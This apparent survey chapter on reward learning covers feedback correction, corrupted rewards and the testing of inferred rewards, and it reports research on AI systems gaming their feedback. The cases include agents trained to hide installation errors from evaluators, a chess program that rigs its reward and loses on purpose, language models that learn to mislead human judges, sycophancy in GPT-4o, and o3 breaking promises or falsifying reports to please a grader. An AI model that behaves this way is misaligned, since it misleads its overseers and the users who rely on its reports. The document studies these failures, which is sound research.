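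The learner keeps a region that contains every private reward it still considers possible, and acts on the reward at the centre. A correction shows that the true reward lies on one side of a cut through that centre. The learner discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, which reduces the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$, where d is the number of unknown weights. Corrections never discard a reward within ε/2 of the true one, so the region can't shrink indefinitely. Dividing the total possible shrinkage by the shrinkage from each correction limits the number of corrections:

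$$M \le 2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon} = O\!\left(d^2\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to at most 48 corrections for two weights and 1,064 for ten. A better algorithm might need fewer, but Amin and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ corrections in the worst case.

In this setting, silence means that the human has examined the policy and found nothing wrong beyond the tolerance. So the bound limits how often the person has to demonstrate, but they still have to check the policy on every task. Amin and colleagues argue that a mistake the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as one. That may be reasonable for a matter of taste, but not for a hidden fault in a bridge.

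The bound also doesn't limit when a surprise happens or how much harm it does. A learner that has done the same task for ten years without a complaint from the human may have no information about the next task. If no possible task could surprise the human any more, the learner has identified the private reward to within ε, but a learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't make this happen.

Demonstrating a complete policy also demands a lot of the person. If the person demonstrates only a single trajectory, Amin and colleagues have them start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a trajectory that starts elsewhere might never reach it. The learner then pools several corrections before updating its estimate, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

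*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) limits the learner's total loss rather than its number of mistakes, but requires more from the human. The paper compares the learner to a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what the senior doctor chooses. The learner is never told how bad its recommendation was. Its total loss still stays below $13\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of attributes, no matter how many patients there are or how awkward the choices. For ten attributes, the limit is about 40, and one mistake can add at most 2 to the total. No algorithm can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the learner to see the senior doctor's choice for every patient, so it doesn't cover periods when the senior doctor is away.

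### Choosing what to ask

A learner that knows its human will be away can ask questions beforehand, and should choose them carefully. Amin and colleagues show how much this can help when the learner can design the tasks. Their method is a binary search like Amin and Singh's earlier one, but it adjusts a known bonus or penalty instead of the odds of a gamble. In each state, the human chooses between staying, with the bonus or penalty added, and moving to a reference state worth zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so seven demonstrations determine each reward to within 0.01, whether there are ten states or ten thousand. But each demonstration contains a choice for every state, so the human's work still grows with the number of states.

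A learner can usually ask only a few questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions to the method tested in Lavaland. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the learner starts from a written reward, then asks the user about the states where the inferred reward is most uncertain.

The most uncertain point isn't always the most valuable one to ask about. Suppose the trip planner has no idea whether the walker prefers the left or right bank of the pond, and the preferred bank is worth half a point more. Asking resolves a full bit of uncertainty and gains a quarter of a point on average. Asking whether the ice is safe resolves less than half a bit, because the planner already thinks it probably is. But the answer lets the planner cross exactly when the ice is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points compared with always going round.

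An agent may have to do something that looks wasteful to learn about a reward. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button. An agent that assumes the best about unknown rewards collects a small nearby coin and never presses the button, so it never learns that a larger coin farther away was worth collecting. A planner that counts only the immediate loss from asking a question will make the same mistake.

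### Reading what people leave behind

People who are absent may still have left evidence of what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot usually arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. If an intact vase stands on the way to a door, whoever uses that door has probably been walking round it. In a similar example from Jeon and colleagues, a carpet beside a paved path is spotless, so people have evidently kept off it and the robot should too.

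The method extends Ziebart's model to a single snapshot. Instead of the probability of a recorded journey, the learner computes the probability of finding the world in its present state $s_0$, adding up every past that could have led there:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the reward parameters θ that make the snapshot most probable, in effect simulating many possible pasts and weighting each by how well it fits the snapshot.

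Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase knocks it over on half of their trips, and someone who does care knocks it over on 5%. An intact vase raises the probability that the person cares from 50% to 65.5% after one trip, and to 96% after five. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would be intact either way, so it is no evidence of whether they care.

Shah and colleagues compared their method with others in small grid worlds. One alternative penalises any change to the room's features. Another penalises the robot for making states unreachable, as breaking a vase does.

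| Task | Written reward only | Penalise change | Penalise lost options | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, unasked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
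| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalised change broke the train immediately, to keep it from moving. The robot that inferred preferences from the state did better because it could distinguish changes that people want from changes they don't. For example, a basket with two apples in it suggested that the person wanted apples picked. In the last row, however, this robot failed when it knew where the person had started. It inferred that they would never have passed the distant vase, and walked straight through the vase. When it was unsure where the person had started, it considered routes that did pass the vase, and so avoided it.

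The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes the person has been there. If the assumed time is too short, the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, but concludes that someone who picked only two apples can't have wanted them much.

All this required a complete model of how the world changes and a handwritten list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with trained networks and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot. That snapshot came from a policy that performed the skill perfectly, whereas the state of a real home also reflects accidents, old habits and unfinished jobs. Shah and colleagues note that their method would also fail to recognise that people want to keep some things they did not create, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

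### Replacing the human judge

When people can't judge an answer, or can't judge enough of them, developers can have a language model judge instead. They write down principles, such as a preference for answers that admit uncertainty, and the model uses them to pick the better of two answers. Developers then train a reward model on these choices in the usual way. The chatbot training that Laidlaw and colleagues suggested also uses a language model as the judge.

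Using a language model to judge cases against written principles removes people from individual judgements, but they still write the principles, choose the model and carry out any checks of its verdicts against their own. The model also learns what a word like "helpful" means from human writing. Written principles resemble the proxy rewards in inverse reward design because people write both with particular cases in mind. But a language model will give a verdict on any case, so it is harder to tell where human guidance ends.

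*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a system in which a language model reads a user's reply to an answer and labels the answer good or bad, without human annotators. The model's instructions list moving on to the next stage as a sign of approval. A user may move on because the answer was right or because they didn't notice that it was wrong, and this instruction makes both count as approval in every conversation.

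Developers can do without human opinions where software can check the result, for example by running tests on a program or comparing the answer to a maths problem with a known solution. Sun and van der Schaar credit reinforcement learning on such tasks with much of the progress in mathematical reasoning, but note that most tasks have no such rule for checking results. They add that even in mathematics no oracle provides the correct answers, so developers have to build the reward from data. A proof checker can verify every step without a stored answer, but someone still has to state the theorem and make sure that the formal version means what they intended.

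Correctness is also rarely all people want. Sun and van der Schaar point out that without discounting, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 300. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, the reward for the short answer falls by only 3%, while the reward for the long one falls almost to zero. No checker can determine how much a reader's time matters, so a person has to choose the discount factor.

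The same is true of whatever the tests omit. If the tests for a travel-booking program check only that it reserves the right hotel, a version that also deletes the user's calendar will pass. Its score is evidence about the hotel booking but not about the calendar, just as Lavaland's training map provided no evidence about lava.

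## Guarding against feedback that is wrong or that the learner can influence

The tests for the travel-booking program left out the calendar, but they were right about the hotel. Feedback can also be wrong about what it covers. When a learner only studies a recording of someone's walks, it has no influence over where the errors occur. But a learner that acts on feedback seeks out the options with the best feedback, and an option can receive the best feedback either because it is good or because an error favours it.

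Suppose the trip planner chooses among 100 routes, each rated by an app. Ninety-nine ratings are accurate, but a fault gives the last route the highest rating, 0, when its true value is −25. The average error across the routes is 0.25 points, but the planner takes the highest-rated route, so every morning it relies on a rating that is wrong by 25 points.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes several such problems. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race. An imagined household robot learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. A learner that infers its reward from a person can have the same problem if it systematically misreads one of the person's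 actions as a wish to stay in a certain place.

Their model adds a corruption function to the Markov decision process:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

$\dot R(s)$ is the true reward in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat R(s)$ is the reward the learner observes there. $C_s$ turns every reward into 1 in the shower and doesn't change the reward where the sensor works.

If the designer places no limits on the true reward or the corruption, the observed reward is useless as evidence. For any true reward function and corruption function that together explain the readings, another pair explains them equally well. It replaces each true reward x with 1 − x, and its corruption function undoes that change before applying the old one. The best states under the first pair are the worst under the second. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible.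 Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed this bound for their argument about irrational people. A robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes can't rule out that the reading for cakes is the false one.

Designers usually know more than this. They might know that the sensor works in the laboratory and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that a learner with this knowledge can still do very badly, even in an easy environment where it can reach every state, stay in any state and find high rewards in many places. They compare a learner that maximises the observed reward with one that uses the observed reward to estimate the true reward and maximises that estimate. In the worst case, both lose 1 − 1/n of reward per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

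The learner that weighs evidence can end up preferring the worst state. After visiting every state, it prefers one based on its prior and the readings. But it would have seen the same readings if that state were really the worst and a fault had inflated its reward, while another fault had hidden the reward of the best state. Revisiting the states gives the same readings. A learner with an accurate prior will do better than this on average, but treating feedback as evidence doesn't help when the learner can't check it.

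### Several sources of evidence

The robot is stuck because it can only learn about the shower's reward by standing in the shower, where the sensor is faulty. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if a learner in one state can also receive information about another state's reward. A person's demonstrations provide decoupled feedback because each choice is evidence about the rewards of the states it leads to. Stories also provide it, as do careful human evaluations of situations the learner isn't currently in.

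Their smallest example has two states and possible rewards of 0 and 1, and the learner knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reveals only its own reward | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Each state reveals both rewards | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

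In the second row, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. In general, the learner can find a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. At most q of those observations can be wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that under these conditions the learner identifies the whole reward function in finite expected time, and that average regret per step then falls to zero for the learner that weighs evidence.

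The vote works only if the errors depend on where the learner observes from. If the same mistaken person supplies the feedback everywhere, all the observations can share the same error. A walker who wrongly thinks the road is closed is only one source of evidence about it, however many mornings the learner watches, and a friend who read the same out-of-date notice adds little. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumption suits faulty sensors, and that an irrational demonstrator or a biased evaluator probably needs a different analysis.

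Without a second source, a learner can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues consider quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. If 30 of 100 states have high readings and 2 of those readings are false, a random choice among the 30 picks a false one 1 time in 15. A learner that always takes the top reading may pick a false one every time. But the random choice usually misses the best state when the readings are right, and the method helps only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

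### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Unlike accidental sensor faults, an evaluator's errors can lean in a predictable direction because of what the evaluator can't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF with an evaluator who compares records of an agent's work, such as log files, without seeing everything the agent did.

Let s stand for a full course of events, G(s) for its total true reward, and o for the record that the evaluator reads. The evaluator has a belief B(s | o) about what happened, given the record, and compares records by softmax choice using the average

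$$\hat G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. When that is false, even with unlimited data it learns how good each course of events looks to the evaluator rather than how good it is, and it trains the agent to produce whatever looks best.

Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of error: overestimation, $E^+$, is how much better events look than they are, and underestimation, $E^-$, is how much worse they look. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does and has more overestimation on average. It shows *overjustification* if it is actually worse than the best policy and has less underestimation. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

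Their main theorem covers records that depend on events without any randomness. If RLHF's favourite policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't one of RLHF's favourites, then RLHF's favourite must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for how good it looks on average. Then

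$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the left side is larger for it than for the best policy. The right side can be larger only if there is more overestimation or less underestimation than with the best policy.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips. The agent can add a short instruction to its command to discard any error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had never tried.

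An example shows how training goes wrong. Suppose the installation works half the time, and success is worth 4 points, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3 and no attempt 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values it at −0.3.

| Agent's choice | True average | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | −0.3 |
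| Install, showing errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install, hiding errors | 0.5 | 1.85 |

Hiding errors looks best until the evaluator's suspicion of an empty log reaches two thirds. Lang and colleagues trained agents in their own version of the example, and the agents switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. In a companion example, successfully installing another package produces no message by default, but the agent can choose to produce a long log that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, RLHF teaches the agent to produce the log every time.

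### When the true reward can still be recovered

A developer who knew what evaluators believe on reading each record could correct for it. Lang and colleagues work out how much the comparisons would then reveal. List the beliefs in a matrix B, and let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a total for each course of events. The comparisons determine the true totals up to a constant exactly when

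$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}.$$

The left side contains every change to the totals that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every record. Adding a nonzero change of this kind to the totals would leave the evaluator's comparisons the same, so no amount of comparison data could be used to determine whether the change was present.

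The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the comparisons reveal only an average of the values of success with hidden errors and ordinary success. A reward function that greatly overvalues the first and undervalues the second enough to keep the average the same fits the comparisons perfectly. A learner that picked it would hide errors despite having the right model of the evaluator. The example with the long log passes the test, and the learner can recover the true totals.

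Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated settings where standard RLHF had learned a bad policy. It produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain there. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred totals.

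All this requires the developer to know the evaluators' beliefs, which differ from person to person. In a complicated task, people don't form beliefs about every detail. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to them, and showing evaluators everything in a fraction of cases. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves couldn't be fooled, even by an empty log, because they could work out how often the agent fails.

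### Why a helpful assistant may hide things

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that forbidding an ideal assistant to hide anything would sometimes make it less helpful. The assistant shares the person's reward, as in the assistance games described earlier, but each of them sees only part of what happens. In the paper, an action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward while giving the person more information.

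Often an ideal assistant has no reason to interfere. In one example, a program has a 50% chance of installing correctly on a machine that keeps no logs. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person shouldn't. If the assistant switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success, which raises the average to 0.5. The assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas RLHF in the CUDA example trained the assistant to hide them. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere when the person also plays their best strategy.

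An assistant that knows something the person doesn't may have a reason to hide information from them. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and the assistant can see which ones would work with the other software on the machine. If it can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whichever version the person picks will work.

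Taken alone, the removal gives the person less information than the full list would. But a person who knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that some optimal pair of strategies always avoids it in this sense. An assistant that hides errors and one that hides incompatible versions both suppress text on a screen, so an evaluator has to know the policy behind the suppression to tell whether it informs or misleads.

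No one would need to edit the list if communication were effortless and reliable, but real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

Emmons and colleagues find another incentive to interfere with what the person sees, which arises when the assistant wants to learn their preferences. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers in a shared cluster that have only ordinary processors. They care a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about its brand. If the assistant makes one computer appear to have graphics processors, the choice reveals the person's preference about them, which the assistant can use to schedule later jobs. This counts as interference even at the level of the assistant's whole policy. The incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer.

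People's mistakes create a third incentive. In an example with a computer command, one of two options is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal odds. A long manual page shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better, so its reader expects a difference of 4. A softmax chooser with β = 1 gets 3.86 points on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after the summary. The average is lower with the manual because softmax choosers make many mistakes when they know that the difference is small. The gain from the summary is slight and depends on people really erring in that way. If the apparent mistakes reflect something the person knows and the assistant doesn't, hiding the details could do harm.

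### Learning that the learner can steer

In all these cases the person's true reward stays fixed, however badly the learner observes it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider learners whose own actions help decide which reward function they end up with. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The learner then picks the policy with the highest value of

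$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h).$$

A learner can raise this value by doing better at a given reward or by bringing about a history after which the rule assigns it an easier reward.

Armstrong and colleagues call a process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ, including the people in it, settle the reward, and the history only helps the learner find out which environment it is in:

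$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Otherwise the process is influenceable. It is *riggable* if the learner's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and unriggable if not.

One example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. This rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the parents are like.

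| What the child expects | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently picks either career with even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the middle row, the odds of each answer are the same whichever parent the child asks. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the child's choice of parent decides the career.

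Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the designer allows for enough possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward after every complete history, so the same behaviour is best under both.

This is only partly reassuring, because the matching process may contain rewards that nobody would choose. In the middle row, for example, the correct reward when both parents say banker can be 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward to the opposing side's win. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward is for white winning, so the process is unriggable. But losing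 on purpose is easier than winning, so the program switches the reward and then deliberately loses.

A riggable learner can knowingly accept less reward under every candidate reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Banking is easier and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. Asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, but the child still asks her, because that leaves a reward of 9 instead of the 1 from asking the father.

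| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Under the banker's reward | 9 | 10 |
| Under the doctor's reward | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both rows. But a child who asks the mother ends up with the banker's reward and scores 9, while one who asks the father ends up with the doctor's reward and scores 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never gives up reward with certainty in this way, and that the best policy for any riggable process would do so after some relabelling of its reward functions.

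Riggable learners can also avoid learning. In a small simulated grid, both parents would have said doctor if asked, and the learner had that information. But until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it asked neither parent and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 under the correct reward, when it could have scored 0.9.

### What the remedy requires

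Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened without the learner's interference. A learner told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write one itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that the person would have written had nobody switched the learner on, forging a note doesn't help, because the note provides no information about what the person would have written. To make any learning process uninfluenceable in the same way, the designer chooses a default policy and defines the correct reward as whatever the original process would have produced if the learner had followed that policy. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother, and the learner that used this default knew she would say doctor and went straight for the doctor's stethoscope.

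The learner never sees what would have happened, so it needs a good enough model of people to predict it. The designer must choose a default that leads to a sensible answer and define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to follow. All of this has to be right beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with the wish to keep correcting a learner, and they leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to change.

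In theory, an assistance game avoids the conflict. The person's reward is fixed before play begins, and corrections are evidence about it, so the learner can't expect to gain by steering the corrections. But this relies on the learner's model of how people produce feedback. If people approve of a plan more often after a compliment, a learner whose model doesn't account for flattery will conclude that people value compliments.

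### Approval without correctness

Language models provide evidence of how feedback fails in practice, because developers have trained them on human approval at a very large scale. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested models with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than today's. One model answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was right.

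| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so they weren't getting careless. After RLHF, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so people relied on running a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. Approval rose because people overestimated the outputs more, which is deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' terms.

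The programming reward came from tests rather than from people. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because their evaluators tended to write simple tests. A model that had learned to satisfy this rough imitation of the evaluators' checks also misled the evaluators themselves.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. It doesn't show that the original models had any idea of the evaluators or meant to deceive them, since training would favour a persuasive style either way. Evaluators with more time or better tools might also have caught more errors. A method that detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly did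 little better than chance on the original models.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

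The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how some testers felt that OpenAI's model was slightly off before its release, though offline tests missed the problem. OpenAI released the model anyway because users who tried the new version rated it well.

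Those ratings and the thumbs-up reward both measured whether users liked an answer at the time, so they were likely to share the same error. In Everitt and colleagues' majority vote, counting them as two independent sources would be a mistake. The testers' unease came from a different source, and OpenAI gave it less weight. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its training techniques and build more guardrails for honesty.

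This failure occurred in a product that OpenAI said had 500 million weekly users, so the problem isn't confined to laboratory tasks. It is weaker evidence about causes than Wen and colleagues' experiment, because OpenAI diagnosed the fault in its own system after making more than one change. The rollback shows only that optimising thumbs-up ratings more strongly exposed their flaws. Users' short-term approval can still be useful evidence when something else keeps it in check.

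### Siding with the grader

Neither case shows whether a model is pursuing approval or has just picked up habits that earn it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They use "grader" for whatever process scores a model's output, and call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4.

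A model may suspect that text in a prompt is a test, so the researchers changed its beliefs by further training. They wrote thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a fictional world where, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure compares how often the two copies use a feature f:

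$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{leadership wants } f)$$

If the model treats the grader's verdict as evidence of what its developers want, it should follow the developers once it learns that they disagree with the grader, and the gap should be negative. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader instead.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of one reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. At each stage they trained 36 copies of the model, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of the grader, users, leadership and a fictional European law, and two ways of assigning the preferences within a pair. Over 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose as training went on. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which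 makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from documents.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
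|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents in the left-hand column describe leadership as demanding honesty, yet the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading them. It could keep the promise, and usually did when it believed the grader would reward it for doing so. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

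Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. It usually identified the party a model had been trained to please, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. In an open-weight model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training. In a second model, which seemed to have learned to cheat less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

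The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was weaker and less certain in some tests. The researchers had to refine their documents many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour, and the extra training may have changed the models in other ways. The measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Still, the results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend more on what it expects a grader to reward, even when the model has learned that its developers want something else.

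Adding a penalty for dishonesty may not undo this. A model that keeps its promises because a grader checks them gets the same reward as one that keeps them because its developers want it to, so the reward does not favour the second. Højmark and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that such a penalty may teach a reward-seeking model what graders look for without changing its aims.

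## Testing an inferred reward before relying on it

An inferred reward can look right in every situation where it has been checked and still be wrong in others. The usual check is to set aside some of the recordings, infer a reward from the rest, and see how well it predicts the behaviour in the ones set aside. But because all the recordings come from the same situations, two rewards can predict the held-out behaviour equally well and still disagree elsewhere. For example, scenery values of 15 and 25 predict the same behaviour while the bridge is open, but can disagree when it is closed. The worse reward can even predict better, as it did in Shah and colleagues' mazes.

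A perfect held-out score also doesn't show that a reward is useful for training. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rewards as short Python programs, using demonstrations from a grid game called BabyAI. The model repeatedly revised the programs based on the states they had scored wrongly. With eight demonstrations per task, the programs ranked successful states above unsuccessful ones perfectly on held-out recordings. Yet on one task, opening a matching door, an agent trained on the program succeeded 35% of the time, against 79% for an agent trained on the true reward. Adding intermediate rewards helped a lot on another task, so the program may have rewarded the right goal but given too little credit for progress towards it.

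### Training a policy on the reward

A stronger test is to train a policy on the inferred reward and look at what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good. A good reward looks bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it. To tell a bad reward from failed training, a builder can also score the policy by the inferred reward. If the policy scores well but does things people dislike, that is evidence against the reward itself.

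A bad reward can also look good, because many wrong rewards produce the right behaviour in the environment where the test takes place.

An inferred reward should be tested by training a new policy on it from scratch. Some methods, such as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, produce a policy along with the reward, but that policy can do well even when a new policy trained on the reward does badly. Gleave and colleagues found this in a simulated maze where a ball has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Training on the true reward gave an average return of −5.19. The policy learned alongside an inferred reward did almost as well, at −5.43, but a new policy trained on the same finished reward got −27.3. The inferred reward seems to have been reasonable along the routes the first policy took and wrong in many of the places a new policy visits early in training.

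### Changing the environment

Training in a different environment reveals errors that don't show up in the original one. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards for a small grid that give the same best route when every move succeeds. When moves sometimes slip sideways, the best route under one of the rewards becomes a detour, because the direct route runs past a square with a large penalty. Testing only with reliable moves would not have revealed this difference.

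A builder can test a reward inferred from real people by predicting how they will respond to a change and then observing what they do. Rawat and Rust describe economists "crash testing" policies in simulation. The Danish car study predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. The simulation assumes the inferred preferences are correct, so it can't test them. If Denmark changed the taxes, car owners' actual choices would test them.

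### EPIC

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true reward and can compare the inferred one with it directly. However, subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they lead to the same actions. For example, r and 3r + 7 are far apart but lead to the same actions, while 0.001r and −0.001r are close together but lead to opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first removes any shaping:

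$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If a potential h adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, the expectation falls by exactly that amount, so C(R) stays the same. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

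$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

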